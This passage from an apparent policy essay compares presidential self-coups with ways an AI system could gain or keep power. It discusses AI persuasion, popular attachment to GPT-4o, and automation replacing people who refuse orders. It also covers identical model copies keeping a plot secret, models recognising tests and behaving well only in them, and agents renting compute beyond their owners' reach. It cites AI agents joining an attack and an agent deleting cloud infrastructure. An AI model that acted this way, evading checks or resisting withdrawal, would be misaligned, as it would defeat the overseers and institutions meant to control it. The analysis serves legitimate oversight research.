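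Salib and Goldstein want to change the payoffs by giving AI systems the private-law rights to make contracts, own property and sue when someone harms them. AI systems could then trade with people, and each side would lose a useful partner by destroying the other. If trade raises the value of peace from 3 to 5, a surprise attack worth 4 is no longer better than peace. Conflict can still happen, because a side that expects an attack should still attack. But peace can now last if each side expects it to, much as ten commanders can stop a coup if each expects the others to resist.

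The argument applies the problem of the frightened president to AI. Rights would give an AI system something to lose, so it would need a better chance of success before an attack was worth trying. This is a reason to see the lack of legal status as a source of danger, whereas the borrowed-authority view counts it only as a protection.

One good objection is that the numbers work only while the AI system needs people. If it could take everything we have at little risk, an attack would be worth more than 5, and the contracts wouldn't stop it. Defenders can answer that trade benefits even a partner who is better at everything, but that gives the AI system a reason to trade only if it can't easily rob us.

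Rights would also give an AI system access to resources, because an agent that can own property can keep what it gains. With a bank account, a system could bribe a warehouse manager or rent computers on which to run beyond its owners' reach.

The argument also depends on the system having reasonably stable interests that a contract could satisfy. Some future systems may have them, but a medicine-buying agent whose training led it to put too much weight on keeping shelves full does not, and a salary wouldn't make it stay within its budget.

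Some presidents attempt self-coups even though they already have property, contracts, access to the courts and often a pension. Protections like these remove at most one motive.

Promises of safety also have to last. In 1995 Fujimori's allies in Congress passed an amnesty for soldiers and police accused of abuses in the war against the Shining Path. In 2001, after his government fell, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that the amnesty had no legal effect, and Peruvian courts reopened the cases. In 2009 they convicted Fujimori himself. That was a good outcome for justice, but an AI system deciding whether to trust a legislature's promise could learn from the case that such promises can be undone.

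## Popular followings and the people who carry out orders

Holding office lets a president give orders, but other people have to carry them out, and enough of the public has to tolerate the result. An AI system starts with no soldiers or supporters. Whether this makes the self-coup model a poor fit depends on how much a leader needs these people, and on whether an AI system could win them over or manage without them.

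### Whose support decides the outcome

Pion-Berlin and colleagues compared nine self-coup attempts in countries that were at least minimally democratic. In Pakistan, Uruguay and Peru, the leader closed the legislature with the backing of the armed forces. The other six attempts, in Guatemala, Indonesia, Ecuador, the Gambia, El Salvador and the United States, failed. Of those six leaders, only El Salvador's had the army's support.

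Their explanation is that a president who openly breaks the law loses the usual means of making people obey. Courts won't enforce his orders, legislators have no reason to comply, and either may start proceedings to remove him. Soldiers can overcome these obstacles, as they did in Peru. Without soldiers, a president may be unable to coerce anyone.

El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, walked into the legislature in February 2020 with 50 heavily armed soldiers and police and gave its members a week to approve a loan for his security plan. The soldiers did what he asked, but a few days later the Supreme Court ruled that he had violated the constitution, and he withdrew the threat. He gained more from voters the next year, when his party won a large majority and the new legislators dismissed the court's constitutional judges on their first day.

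Nine cases support only a cautious conclusion. If military backing made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 21 chance that all three successes fell among the four leaders who had the army behind them, because only 4 of the 84 possible sets of three attempts fit that pattern. That is suggestive, but the researchers judged both the backing and the success knowing how each attempt had ended. Their count by regime type also implies four successes under democratic rule, while their discussion names three.

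Some of the cases also fit the pattern less neatly. In the Gambia, Yahya Jammeh left office after neighbouring states moved troops against him, so his own army's refusal can't be the whole explanation. In Ecuador, President Lucio Gutiérrez tried to remove the entire supreme court in 2005, and Congress voted to depose him a few weeks later. The army escorted him out of the palace only after that vote, so it may have followed the winning side without deciding the outcome. A new comparison could draw on more events, since the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, the list the researchers started from, has grown from 943 events to 1,161.

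Chin and Wright, writing in Asia Times, give party leaders a larger role, attributing most failed self-coups to defections by military and party elites. They think open military support helps but isn't always decisive. In South Korea in December 2024, according to GIGA, special forces secured the election commission's buildings on Yoon's orders, but a slow deployment and a crowd of civilians kept them out of the main hall of parliament. The legislators who then voted down martial law included 18 from Yoon's party.

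### How a following protects a leader

Ordinary supporters rarely close a legislature themselves. They help a leader mostly by changing what politicians and officers expect. A legislator who thinks the president's voters will punish him is slower to vote for impeachment, and an officer who expects half the country to take the president's side may stay in barracks.

Yoon's popular following gave him limited help. Most South Koreans opposed martial law at first, but according to GIGA, a growing number of conservative organizations later rallied behind him and justified it. His party was reluctant to hold him to account. Supporters stormed a Seoul courthouse but could not undo the warrant for his detention. Several hundred agents of the Presidential Security Service did delay his arrest by guarding his residence for weeks and blocking the first attempt to take him into custody. Neither they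 nor his supporters could prevent his removal from office.

When Donald Trump tried to stay in power in January 2021, he had a popular following but not the military's support, and the attempt failed, as Pion-Berlin and his co-authors would expect. But in November 2021, 68 percent of Republicans still believed the election had been stolen from him, and in 2024 he won the presidency again. A leader who thinks his supporters may bring him back has less to lose from attempting a self-coup.

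In *Democracy in America?* (2020), the political scientists Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik tested how much misconduct supporters will forgive. They showed about 1,700 Americans pairs of imaginary candidates and asked them to choose. They randomly varied each candidate's party, policies and background, and gave some candidates a position that violated democratic principles. For example, some candidates said that a governor of their party should ignore rulings by judges appointed by the other party. Because they assigned these positions at random, the difference in support measures how much support a candidate loses by holding one.

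Undemocratic behaviour cost a candidate nearly 12 percent of the vote on average. That would be enough to lose most elections, but the average includes contests between two candidates of the same party, where voters could easily punish one of them. When punishing a candidate meant crossing over to the other party, most voters didn't do it. Graham and Svolik estimated that only about 3.5 percent of voters would vote against the candidate they otherwise preferred for behaving undemocratically.

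Graham and Svolik also checked this against a real election. In May 2017 Greg Gianforte, the Republican candidate for Montana's seat in the House of Representatives, assaulted a reporter the day before the vote, when many people had already voted by post. Graham and Svolik compared the postal votes with those cast on the day to estimate how the assault affected his support. Only politically moderate precincts seem to have turned against him, and he won.

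Later research elsewhere has mostly agreed. Svolik and three co-authors ran similar experiments in seven European countries for *In Europe, Democracy Erodes from the Right* (2023), and found that voters on the far right were the most willing to overlook violations. Suthan Krishnarajan's *Rationalizing Democracy* (2023), which uses surveys from the United States and more than 20 other democracies, finds that many people judge the same act to be more democratic when they like the policy that comes with it, so they don't feel they are overlooking anything.

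These experiments are about choosing candidates, so they don't show who would come out to defend a president whose troops had surrounded parliament. Voters tolerated rule-breaking by candidates because of party loyalty and policies they cared about, and most had held those loyalties for years beforehand. An AI system would need another source of such loyalty.

### The people who wanted GPT-4o back

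GPT-4o has come closest of any AI model so far to having a popular following. OpenAI released it in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model until 7 August 2025, when the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. Within hours, people posted petitions and protests, many under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the complaints and the company restored the model as an option.

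Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts that 381 accounts published on X between 6 and 14 August. Two researchers coded every post. About 27 percent described an attachment to the model, often as a friend or confidant, and about 13 percent described depending on it for work. One user who ran a creative business called the model a partner.

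Losing the choice seems to have angered people as much as losing the model. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Lai also found, using lists of phrases, that posts describing a loss of choice were more likely to mention users' rights. She treats this as an association because the posts can't establish cause, but she thinks it helps explain how private complaints became a collective protest.

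Protest did not stop the second retirement. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it did so on schedule. It said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It added that newer models now offered more control over tone and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates how many people liked the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) points out.

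*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) follows the movement over eight months through 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. Posting peaked around the February retirement. About a fifth of the posts with enough text to interpret asked for continued access to GPT-4o, and slightly more asked OpenAI to explain or take responsibility for its decisions. Among the posts that gave a reason, 37 percent mentioned trust or the relationship with the model, and 29 percent mentioned users' rights. Wu used GPT-4o mini to categorize the posts and has so far checked only part of that work against human judgement, so the exact shares are provisional.

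Researchers disagree about what drove the protests. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) presents them as grief over a lost attachment rather than a sober judgement that the new models were worse. It also passes on another researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which would make the attachment itself a safety problem. Wu's figures suggest that grief only partly explains the protests, since many users made arguments about notice, choice and replacements that customers might make about any product.

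People defended GPT-4o against OpenAI, the company entitled to withdraw it, and OpenAI gave way the first time. Their support didn't depend on GPT-4o wanting to survive. At the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI had even asked it to write its own eulogy. So an AI system could acquire a popular following, one of the resources an incumbent has in the self-coup model, even if the disputed premise about motives is false.

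It was a weak following by political standards, though. Users could complain and cancel their subscriptions, but they couldn't vote on the model's removal or stop an engineer from carrying it out. Even while GPT-4o was available, OpenAI had begun switching some sensitive conversations to another model partway through, whichever model the user had picked. Users could miss such a switch more easily than a president's supporters could miss his replacement.

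GPT-4o also had no authority over anybody. The agent that buys medicines for a health ministry does have authority, but few people would protest to keep it. A government assistant could have both authority and a popular following if citizens talked to it every day and it also decided their benefits. If a minister tried to withdraw it after an audit, she might face a crowd of people who trusted it more than they trusted her.

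### Changing minds and winning loyalty

An AI system could also try to recruit supporters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that measured how good current systems are at changing minds. The experiments involved 6,923 people and ran between October 2025 and May 2026.

In the first three, participants rated how much they agreed with a position on a British policy issue, from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with an AI system or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated the position again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human.

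The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Some of them later made a second attempt, after about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

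| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to a human, depending on the group.

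The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the volume of what they write. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the restricted one. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants were poor at noticing them.

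In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a real £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of this had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered about policy issues, five to ten months after their conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

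A system that can shift strangers' views by 13 points in 15 minutes is a serious political tool, but agreeing with a position isn't the same as being loyal to whoever argued for it. Someone persuaded by an AI agent that the health ministry should buy more medicine abroad might still not care when the ministry switches the agent off. The participants in these experiments couldn't have become loyal to an AI as such, because nobody told them they were talking to one. They risked at most £1, and the experiments didn't test how anyone would vote.

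Supporters of a threatened leader stay with him when the news is bad, when their friends disagree, and sometimes when the police are there. Party loyalty had that effect on most of the voters in Graham and Svolik's experiment. A chatbot might build similar loyalty through hundreds of conversations, and the #keep4o users show that attachment can form that way. But GPT-4o's admirers weren't the targets of a political campaign, and the people in the persuasion experiments had no history with the chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the persuasive effect.

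Persuasion may be more useful to an AI system for influencing who wins elections than for gaining followers. Yoon won the 2022 election by less than one percentage point. In a contest that close, a small shift in opinion that lasted until polling day would be enough to change the winner. The new leader would have the mandate, army and party that the AI system lacks, but no particular reason to obey it.

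### Replacing the people who might refuse

An AI system wouldn't need a following among soldiers and officials if it, or somebody using it, could do without them. Davidson and colleagues make the fullest case that advanced AI could remove the need for human cooperation, although the beneficiary in their argument is a human leader.

Even a dictator, they argue, depends on soldiers to supply his force, civil servants to apply his rules and workers to keep the economy running. Because he has to keep earning their loyalty, all of these people have a little power over him. If AI systems become able to do this work, a leader could replace people whose loyalty is uncertain with machines whose loyalty somebody has specified in advance.

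Armed forces would have a strong reason to automate, because a rival might do it first. Governments might do so to save money or improve services, and some leaders would welcome staff who don't object to orders. Davidson and his co-authors expect public pressure to make such systems follow the law as well as their superiors, and don't expect them to be slavishly loyal by default. But a president may insist on obedience as commander-in-chief, and a government that fears losing a war may accept a badly designed chain of command as the smaller risk. Good behaviour is also hard to specify, because the authorities disagree about what is legal in a constitutional crisis, and somebody has to decide in advance whose interpretation the system should follow.

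In one of their examples, which doesn't involve weapons, an AI company trains a system to replace its senior engineers and follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but managers say these would harm productivity. The company's leaders then have a workforce that will carry out legal instructions a human engineer might have refused, such as an instruction to build a hidden loyalty into the next model.

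Human reluctance to carry out unethical or illegal orders has been an important check on power throughout history, and replacing people with AI systems would remove it. A leader wouldn't have to automate the whole army to do this, as long as the remaining soldiers stayed in barracks. Afterwards he could replace even the people who had helped him.

In South Korea, according to GIGA, many of the troops complied with Yoon's unlawful orders, but others refused or deliberately stalled, and the delays gave legislators time to reach the chamber. Soldiers who met civilians at the doors also had to decide how much force to use. Machines that carried out the president's orders immediately might have sealed the building before the vote.

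One objection is that machines could be better than soldiers at refusing illegal orders. A soldier may obey an illegal order because he is afraid, or because he doesn't know it is illegal. Developers could train every military AI system to refuse to join a coup, and a president couldn't frighten these systems or offer them promotions. Davidson and his co-authors recommend something close to this, together with rules that stop any one person from directing enough military AI to seize power. They concede that armies may not want such systems. The military AI of early 2025 followed instructions while human operators judged whether they were legal, and commanders may be unwilling to let a machine overrule them.

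A robot army that can refuse a president's order to close parliament can also refuse a lawful government's orders. This discretion protects the country if the army's judgement is sound, but otherwise it gives the machines a veto over who governs, much as the palace army had under the Tang eunuchs. The problem matters more for AI systems that might act for themselves. Giving the systems no discretion makes a self-coup by the president easier, while giving them a lot increases the danger from the systems themselves. Dividing control among several officials and suppliers reduces both risks somewhat, because no single person or faulty model then controls most of the force.

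### Work that still needs people

Davidson and his co-authors say this argument depends on AI becoming far more capable than it was in 2025 and being widely used in armies and governments. Both conditions matter because wherever people still do the work, a leader or an AI system acting for itself needs their cooperation.

The medicine-buying agent can choose a supplier and pay for a shipment, but other people drive the lorry, unlock the warehouse and hand the tablets to patients. Electricians and technicians keep the agent's computers running. All of these people cooperate because the ministry backs the agent, and none of them would fight for the agent.

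Automation can lower the chance that an unlawful order is refused. Suppose the order has to pass through ten people in turn, each with an independent 10 percent chance of refusing. It gets past all ten about 35 percent of the time. If machines that never refuse take over eight of the ten jobs, it gets through 81 percent of the time.

For an AI system, the number of people who must carry out an order may matter less than whether they can tell that something is wrong. The officer in charge of closing parliament knows what the order means, but an order to send antibiotics to a different warehouse looks routine. If ten people must carry out an order and each has only a 1 percent chance of refusing, because nothing seems wrong, it gets through about 90 percent of the time, even without automation. This calculation assumes that people decide independently. In practice they watch their colleagues,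 so one refusal can encourage others, and several people complying can make the next one doubt himself.

An AI system therefore needs people's active support only when they recognize its orders as wrong. A self-coup nearly always requires at least one such order, because it disables a body whose members will object. The agent could reroute shipments for years with the help of unsuspecting staff, but it would have trouble getting a guard to keep the auditors out of the building.

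Armies and ministries have automated very different amounts of this work. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade reported that it had attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with ground robots and drones and no infantry. But people controlled the machines remotely, and any of them could have refused. The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each strike. The number of people who could refuse has fallen fastest where one operator can control many machines. This evidence is one to three years old, and armies at war change their equipment quickly.

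Office work needs fewer people. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent demands for money without an official checking each case, years before modern language models existed. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports from 2026 that political campaigns have started using AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters, a job that once needed volunteers who believed in the candidate. A campaign can now reach more voters than its volunteers could write to.

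An AI system could therefore exercise considerable power through payments, records and messages before it had any loyal supporters. The medicine-buying agent could leave forty hospitals short of medicine without human help. But if the ministry sent a technician to unplug it, the agent would need someone to stop him.

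## One system working in many offices at once

A president who wants to control the legislature and the courts has to win over or sideline the people who work there. A widely used AI model may already be at work in all of these places. The model behind a health ministry's medicine-buying agent, for example, could also draft questions for the parliamentary committee that oversees the ministry, summarize files for the court that audits it, and write bids for the companies that sell it medicine. These organizations would have separate contracts and give the model different instructions, but every copy would come from the same training.

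James Madison explained in *Federalist No. 51* (1788) why dividing a government into branches should stop any one of them from taking over. He thought the people in each branch needed the means to resist the others and a personal motive to do so, in addition to powers set out on paper. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. He also wanted the members of each branch to have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others.

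Madison's argument depends on each branch having its own people. If a legislature loses its powers, its members lose influence and perhaps their jobs, so they have a reason to resist. An AI model that drafts their questions doesn't have that reason, because it holds no seat.

The nearest human equivalent to one AI system working in many offices is a ruling party with members in every branch. Such a party served Bukele better than soldiers had. But party members have their own careers and consciences, as when some legislators from Yoon's own party voted against him.

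The self-coup model is in one respect a poor fit for an AI system working in every branch of government. Fujimori closed Congress because he couldn't make it agree with him, but a system that already did much of Congress's work might never need to close it. The result could still be a government without working checks, and it might come about more easily. How much more easily depends on how alike the system's copies are and what their offices let them do.

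### How many independent parties a plot needs

Finnveden, who with Davidson and Hadshar wrote the like-for-like comparison, argues that checks and balances that work between humans could fail between AI systems. A human conspiracy of thousands will probably include someone who causes trouble for it. An AI conspiracy of the same size might involve copies of only a handful of models. If one copy has aims its developers didn't intend, other copies of that model probably share them, because they had the same training. Models from rival companies might have different aims, but they would need a deal between only a few parties, and humans often manage to make deals that small.

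He thinks the difference comes from how minds are made. Each human brain grows separately, from genes and a culture that vary from person to person, while a developer can copy software exactly. Training a very capable model is also so expensive that it makes economic sense to train a few and use them everywhere.

Suppose, for illustration, that each independent participant in a plot has a 0.5 percent chance of exposing it. Each then has a 0.995 chance of keeping quiet, and the chance that all *n* participants keep quiet is 0.995 to the power *n*.

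| Who takes part | Independent parties | Chance that the plot stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people who decide independently | 1,000 | 0.7% |
| Copies of AI models that behave as 50 independent groups | 50 | 78% |
| Copies of three AI models, where all copies of a model act alike | 3 | 98.5% |

In the last row, the plot is equally likely to stay secret whether the three models run a thousand copies or a million. The chance of secrecy falls to one half only when the copies behave as about 138 independent groups, so the result depends on how alike the copies are.

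Finnveden's argument also requires the copies to behave consistently, though, and identical copies may not. The 0.5 percent could mean that one model in 200 always exposes plots and the rest never do, in which case three models would keep the secret 98.5 percent of the time. But it could also mean that any copy of any model will expose a plot on one occasion in 200. This is possible because language models usually choose their words partly at random, and copies in different offices read different documents. In that case, a thousand identical copies would leak as readily as a thousand people, and the plot would stay secret only 0.7 percent of the time.

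According to METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The roughly 500 others stayed out of it, but that doesn't mean they exposed it.

The figure for people is probably too low as well. Plotters recruit people they trust, who know what will happen to them if they talk, so the decisions of a thousand conspirators aren't independent. Yoon's declaration of martial law took most of the country by surprise despite months of planning.

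Exposing a plot also helps only if somebody believes the disclosure. Finnveden expects that very capable AI systems could leave humans unable to tell whether a plot exists. If some systems accused others of plotting and asked for protection in return, officials would need to work out which were telling the truth, and they might treat the accusation as a malfunction. If they believed only one disclosure in ten, a plot with 1,000 fully independent participants would survive about 61 percent of the time.

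Open disagreement between AI systems would not necessarily protect the people caught between them either. Finnveden points out that Cortés conquered the Aztec empire despite fighting other Spaniards along the way, and that Pizarro's men conquered Peru despite fighting a civil war in the middle of the conquest.

### Models that make the same mistakes

The best evidence that AI models are alike is that they make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means a perfect match. The figure for human forecasters is usually between 0.1 and 0.3.

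Under a standard formula, averaging *n* forecasters is worth as much as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) forecasters with unrelated errors, where *r* is the correlation between any two of the *n* forecasters' errors. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1 independent forecasters, but three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth only about 1.2. At that correlation, an official who consults three chatbots learns very little more than if she had consulted one.

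*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a test question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on one collection of results and 60 percent on another, roughly double the baseline rate or more. Models from the same developer or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, so better AI may not provide better second opinions.

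Courts would face this problem if judges polled several models on a point of law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 chose the right answer on 98.4 percent of questions, but the majority vote did not always match it.

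Using different models helps somewhat. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough estimates of quantities. On three of its four sets of questions, errors correlated at about 0.9 between two answers from the same model and about 0.6 between answers from different models. Both correlations were lower on the fourth set. Once the error that a model's answers shared on each question was removed, the remaining differences between them looked random. Copies of a model therefore seem to share a leaning, with some independent noise, and a plot would depend on that shared leaning.

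These studies measured wrong answers, which are weak evidence that models would join a conspiracy. Models may make the same mistakes because a question has a plausible wrong answer or because they learned from much the same text, and neither would give them the same goals.

The studies bear more directly on a failure that needs no conspiracy. Suppose the medicine-buying agent splits a large order into several of $9,900 so that nobody will question it, and records a plausible reason. The audit court's assistant, which runs on the same model, accepts the reason because it would have written much the same thing. The two copies never communicate, and neither has to seek power. The check fails because both copies share the same flawed judgment. Nobody has disabled the check, so this isn't a self-coup even in the loosened sense.

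### How far the same models have spread

In the United States, whose constitution Madison was defending, the same few AI products are now approved for use in more than one branch of government. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, announced in August 2025 that it had added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to the schedule from which agencies order (GSA, 2025). It also launched USAi, a platform where any federal agency can try AI models at no cost. FedScoop reported that the first models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

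The Senate's administrators approved ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot in March 2026 for work with official Senate data, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. Staff can have a free licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT. In a memo, they suggested using Copilot to draft documents, prepare briefing material and do research. House staff may use the same three products and Claude, The New York Times reported in *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*. ChatGPT and Gemini are thus approved in both chambers, and both are also on the executive branch's purchasing schedule. Microsoft has built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models, so it adds less variety than an independent product would.

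Less is known about the courts, because the federal judiciary, like Congress, publishes little about its AI policies. Some use became known through errors. In October 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that members of their staff had used ChatGPT and Perplexity to help prepare rulings that the judges later withdrew because of mistakes.

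The lists also change with politics. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*, noted that the Senate memo left out Claude while its developer, Anthropic, was in dispute with the Trump administration. Lee didn't claim that the dispute was the reason, and it may not have been. But the executive's 2025 lists may be out of date for similar reasons. If a president's quarrel with a supplier decided which assistants legislators could use, the executive would have a say in who works for the legislature, which Madison wanted to prevent.

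Approving a chatbot for office use gives it little power. According to NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026), the Senate still hadn't authorized any AI agents in September 2026, and its rules barred the approved tools from opening internal drives, shared folders or email on their own. The House policy, adopted in 2024, generally limits AI to internal work that involves no sensitive information and no major decisions. These systems are advisory, and each copy sees little beyond what a staff member chooses to show it. A model would need much wider access in several branches to coordinate anything between them. NPR also quoted critics who think the Senate is too cautious, and the rules will probably loosen.

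Approved lists show what officials may use, but not how much they use it. The nearest figures on use come from business. Chin and colleagues argue that systems made up of people are less likely to fail together, and that concentration in the AI market makes joint failure more likely. They cite an estimate that the three largest suppliers account for 88 percent of enterprise use. The estimate comes from a report by Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) for the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which drew on a survey of about 500 American business decision-makers. They estimated that Anthropic had 40 percent, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. These figures approximate shares of spending, although the report also describes the total as usage.

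The concentration has since increased. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), published in November, puts Anthropic at 55 percent of business spending on direct access to models, OpenAI at 31 percent and Google at 9 percent, a combined 95 percent. Usage is more spread out than spending, since open-source models, which anyone can download and run, account for 4 percent of the spending but 19 percent of the usage.

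Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic. Another venture capital firm, a16z, has invested in OpenAI, and its *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race* puts OpenAI first instead, with about 56 percent of business spending. The surveys cover different customers and dates, so they can't settle who is ahead, but both suggest that a few companies take most of the money.

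Businesses often buy AI from more than one supplier, according to spending records from Ramp, a company that sells corporate cards. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 44.8 percent of the businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic, 40.6 percent paid OpenAI, and 56.8 percent paid for any AI at all. At least 28.6 percent must therefore have paid both, which is half of the businesses that bought AI. Ramp's customers aren't typical of all firms, and especially not of governments. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* reports that switching between models is also getting easier.

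A government can end up with one model in many offices without intending to, because its contractors choose which models their products run on. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) notes that a small number of large firms provide much of the computing, model access and tools that American public agencies, researchers and smaller firms use. The health ministry might take care to buy its agent and its audit software from different companies, then find that both products run on the same model.

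### What overseers gain from likeness

The similarity between copies of a model would help them carry out a plot, but it also helps people prevent one. A ministry with 1,000 officials has to judge each of them separately. If it uses 1,000 copies of a model, it can learn a good deal about all of them by inspecting one, and it could in principle remove them all at once by withdrawing the model.

Suppose that 1 percent of officials would join a plot and that vetting catches 90 percent of those. Of the 1,000 officials, about ten would join and about one would get past vetting. Now suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the model would join a plot, and that vetting is equally good. On average, one disloyal copy again gets through, but there is a 99.9 percent chance that none do and a 0.1 percent chance that all 1,000 do. The two arrangements are about equally bad for petty corruption, but the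 copies are much more dangerous when it comes to a seizure of power, because that needs many participants at once.

In return, the ministry can spend on one inspection what it would have spent on a thousand. If that raised the chance of catching a disloyal model from 90 to 99.9 percent, the risk of all the copies getting through would drop to 1 in 100,000.

Inspectors can test a model in ways they can't test a person. They can put it through a thousand simulated coups and erase its memory after each one. If a model would give itself away in 0.5 percent of such tests, independently each time, testers who ran 1,000 of them would have a 99.3 percent chance of seeing it happen at least once, by the same calculation as for the 1,000 human plotters.

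Testing works only if the model behaves in tests as it does at work. A model that could recognize a test might behave well in all 1,000 tests, as would a human plotter who knew he was being tested. The result also applies only to the version tested, and suppliers replace their models often.

In the United States, GSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology announced a partnership in 2026 to develop consistent ways of testing AI systems before agencies use them. Shared testing makes sense when agencies are buying the same few products, but a flaw that the tests missed would reach every agency that relied on them. It would be safer if the legislature and the courts did some testing of their own.

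Another defence is to make the copies less alike. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues apply the logic of the separation of powers to AI and recommend keeping open-source, public and private models in competition. They also want publicly owned computing, so that governments don't depend entirely on systems that companies control.

Using a second supplier reduces missed errors, but only to a limited extent. Suppose the ministry's assistant and the audit court's assistant each miss 10 percent of bad orders. If their misses were unrelated, only 1 percent of bad orders would get past both. If the correlations between the small models' errors also held for missed orders, about 6 percent would get past both assistants if they used different models, and about 9 percent if they used the same one.

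A second or third supplier helps much less against a plot. In the earlier calculation, if all copies of a model act alike, a plot within one model stays secret 99.5 percent of the time, and a plot across three models 98.5 percent. The main benefit of three suppliers is that three models would have to agree to a plot in the first place. The drawbacks are that the government has three models to inspect and a greater chance that at least one of them is bad.

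Giving copies different instructions is an easier way to make them behave differently. An assistant that the audit court has told to look for split orders will probably notice them more often than one that the ministry has told to keep hospitals stocked. But instructions change what a copy looks for more easily than what it knows, so the copies might still share a mistake from their training.

A person can still give the most independent second opinion available. A human auditor has her own career and sources, and her blind spots differ from an AI system's. *Liberty by Design* points out that an institution without human staff has nobody to refuse a wrongful order or alert the public to it.

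### Checks that take days or months

Most institutional checks are slow compared with software. A legislature may need hours to weeks to act, a constitutional court often needs months, and voters may have to wait years for an election.

An AI agent with the right access could move money, change passwords, alter records or send a message to every employee before any of these bodies had met. Other steps in a seizure of power, such as occupying a parliament building or passing a law, would still take days or longer because they depend on people or formal procedure.

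Many copies working together make the fast steps even faster. If 1,000 copies each altered one record a minute, they would alter 60,000 in an hour. Undoing the damage can also take much longer than causing it. Chin and colleagues describe a December 2025 incident in which an AI agent deleted and rewrote part of Amazon's cloud service, causing an outage of more than 13 hours.

Fast systems can have fast checks if somebody builds them in beforehand. Chin and colleagues mention the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another so quickly that American share prices plunged within minutes. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading helped stop the fall, and most prices recovered the same afternoon. Regulators published a useful explanation almost five months later, too late to limit the damage.

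Courts and legislatures can't work in five-second intervals, but they may still feel pressure to speed up. Chin and colleagues describe a loop in which algorithms raise the pace everyone expects, which leads others to adopt algorithms to keep up. An audit court with 60,000 altered records to examine would need an AI system to read them, and it would probably buy that system from one of the ministry's suppliers.

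## How easily authority can be withdrawn

Slow checks matter less if somebody can quickly take power away from a leader or an AI system that abuses it. Constitutions deliberately make it hard to do this to an elected leader. An AI system's operator, the company or agency that runs it, can usually switch it off without a vote. The borrowed-authority view depends largely on this difference. But switching a system off is only part of withdrawing its authority, and often the easiest part.

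### Removing an elected leader

An incumbent can be voted out, resign, or be removed through impeachment. Voters don't need proof of wrongdoing to reject a president, but they have to wait for the next election, and he may use the state's resources to influence it. Leaders seldom resign unless they expect something worse if they stay. Richard Nixon resigned as US president in August 1974 after senior Republicans told him that he had too little support in the Senate to survive a trial.

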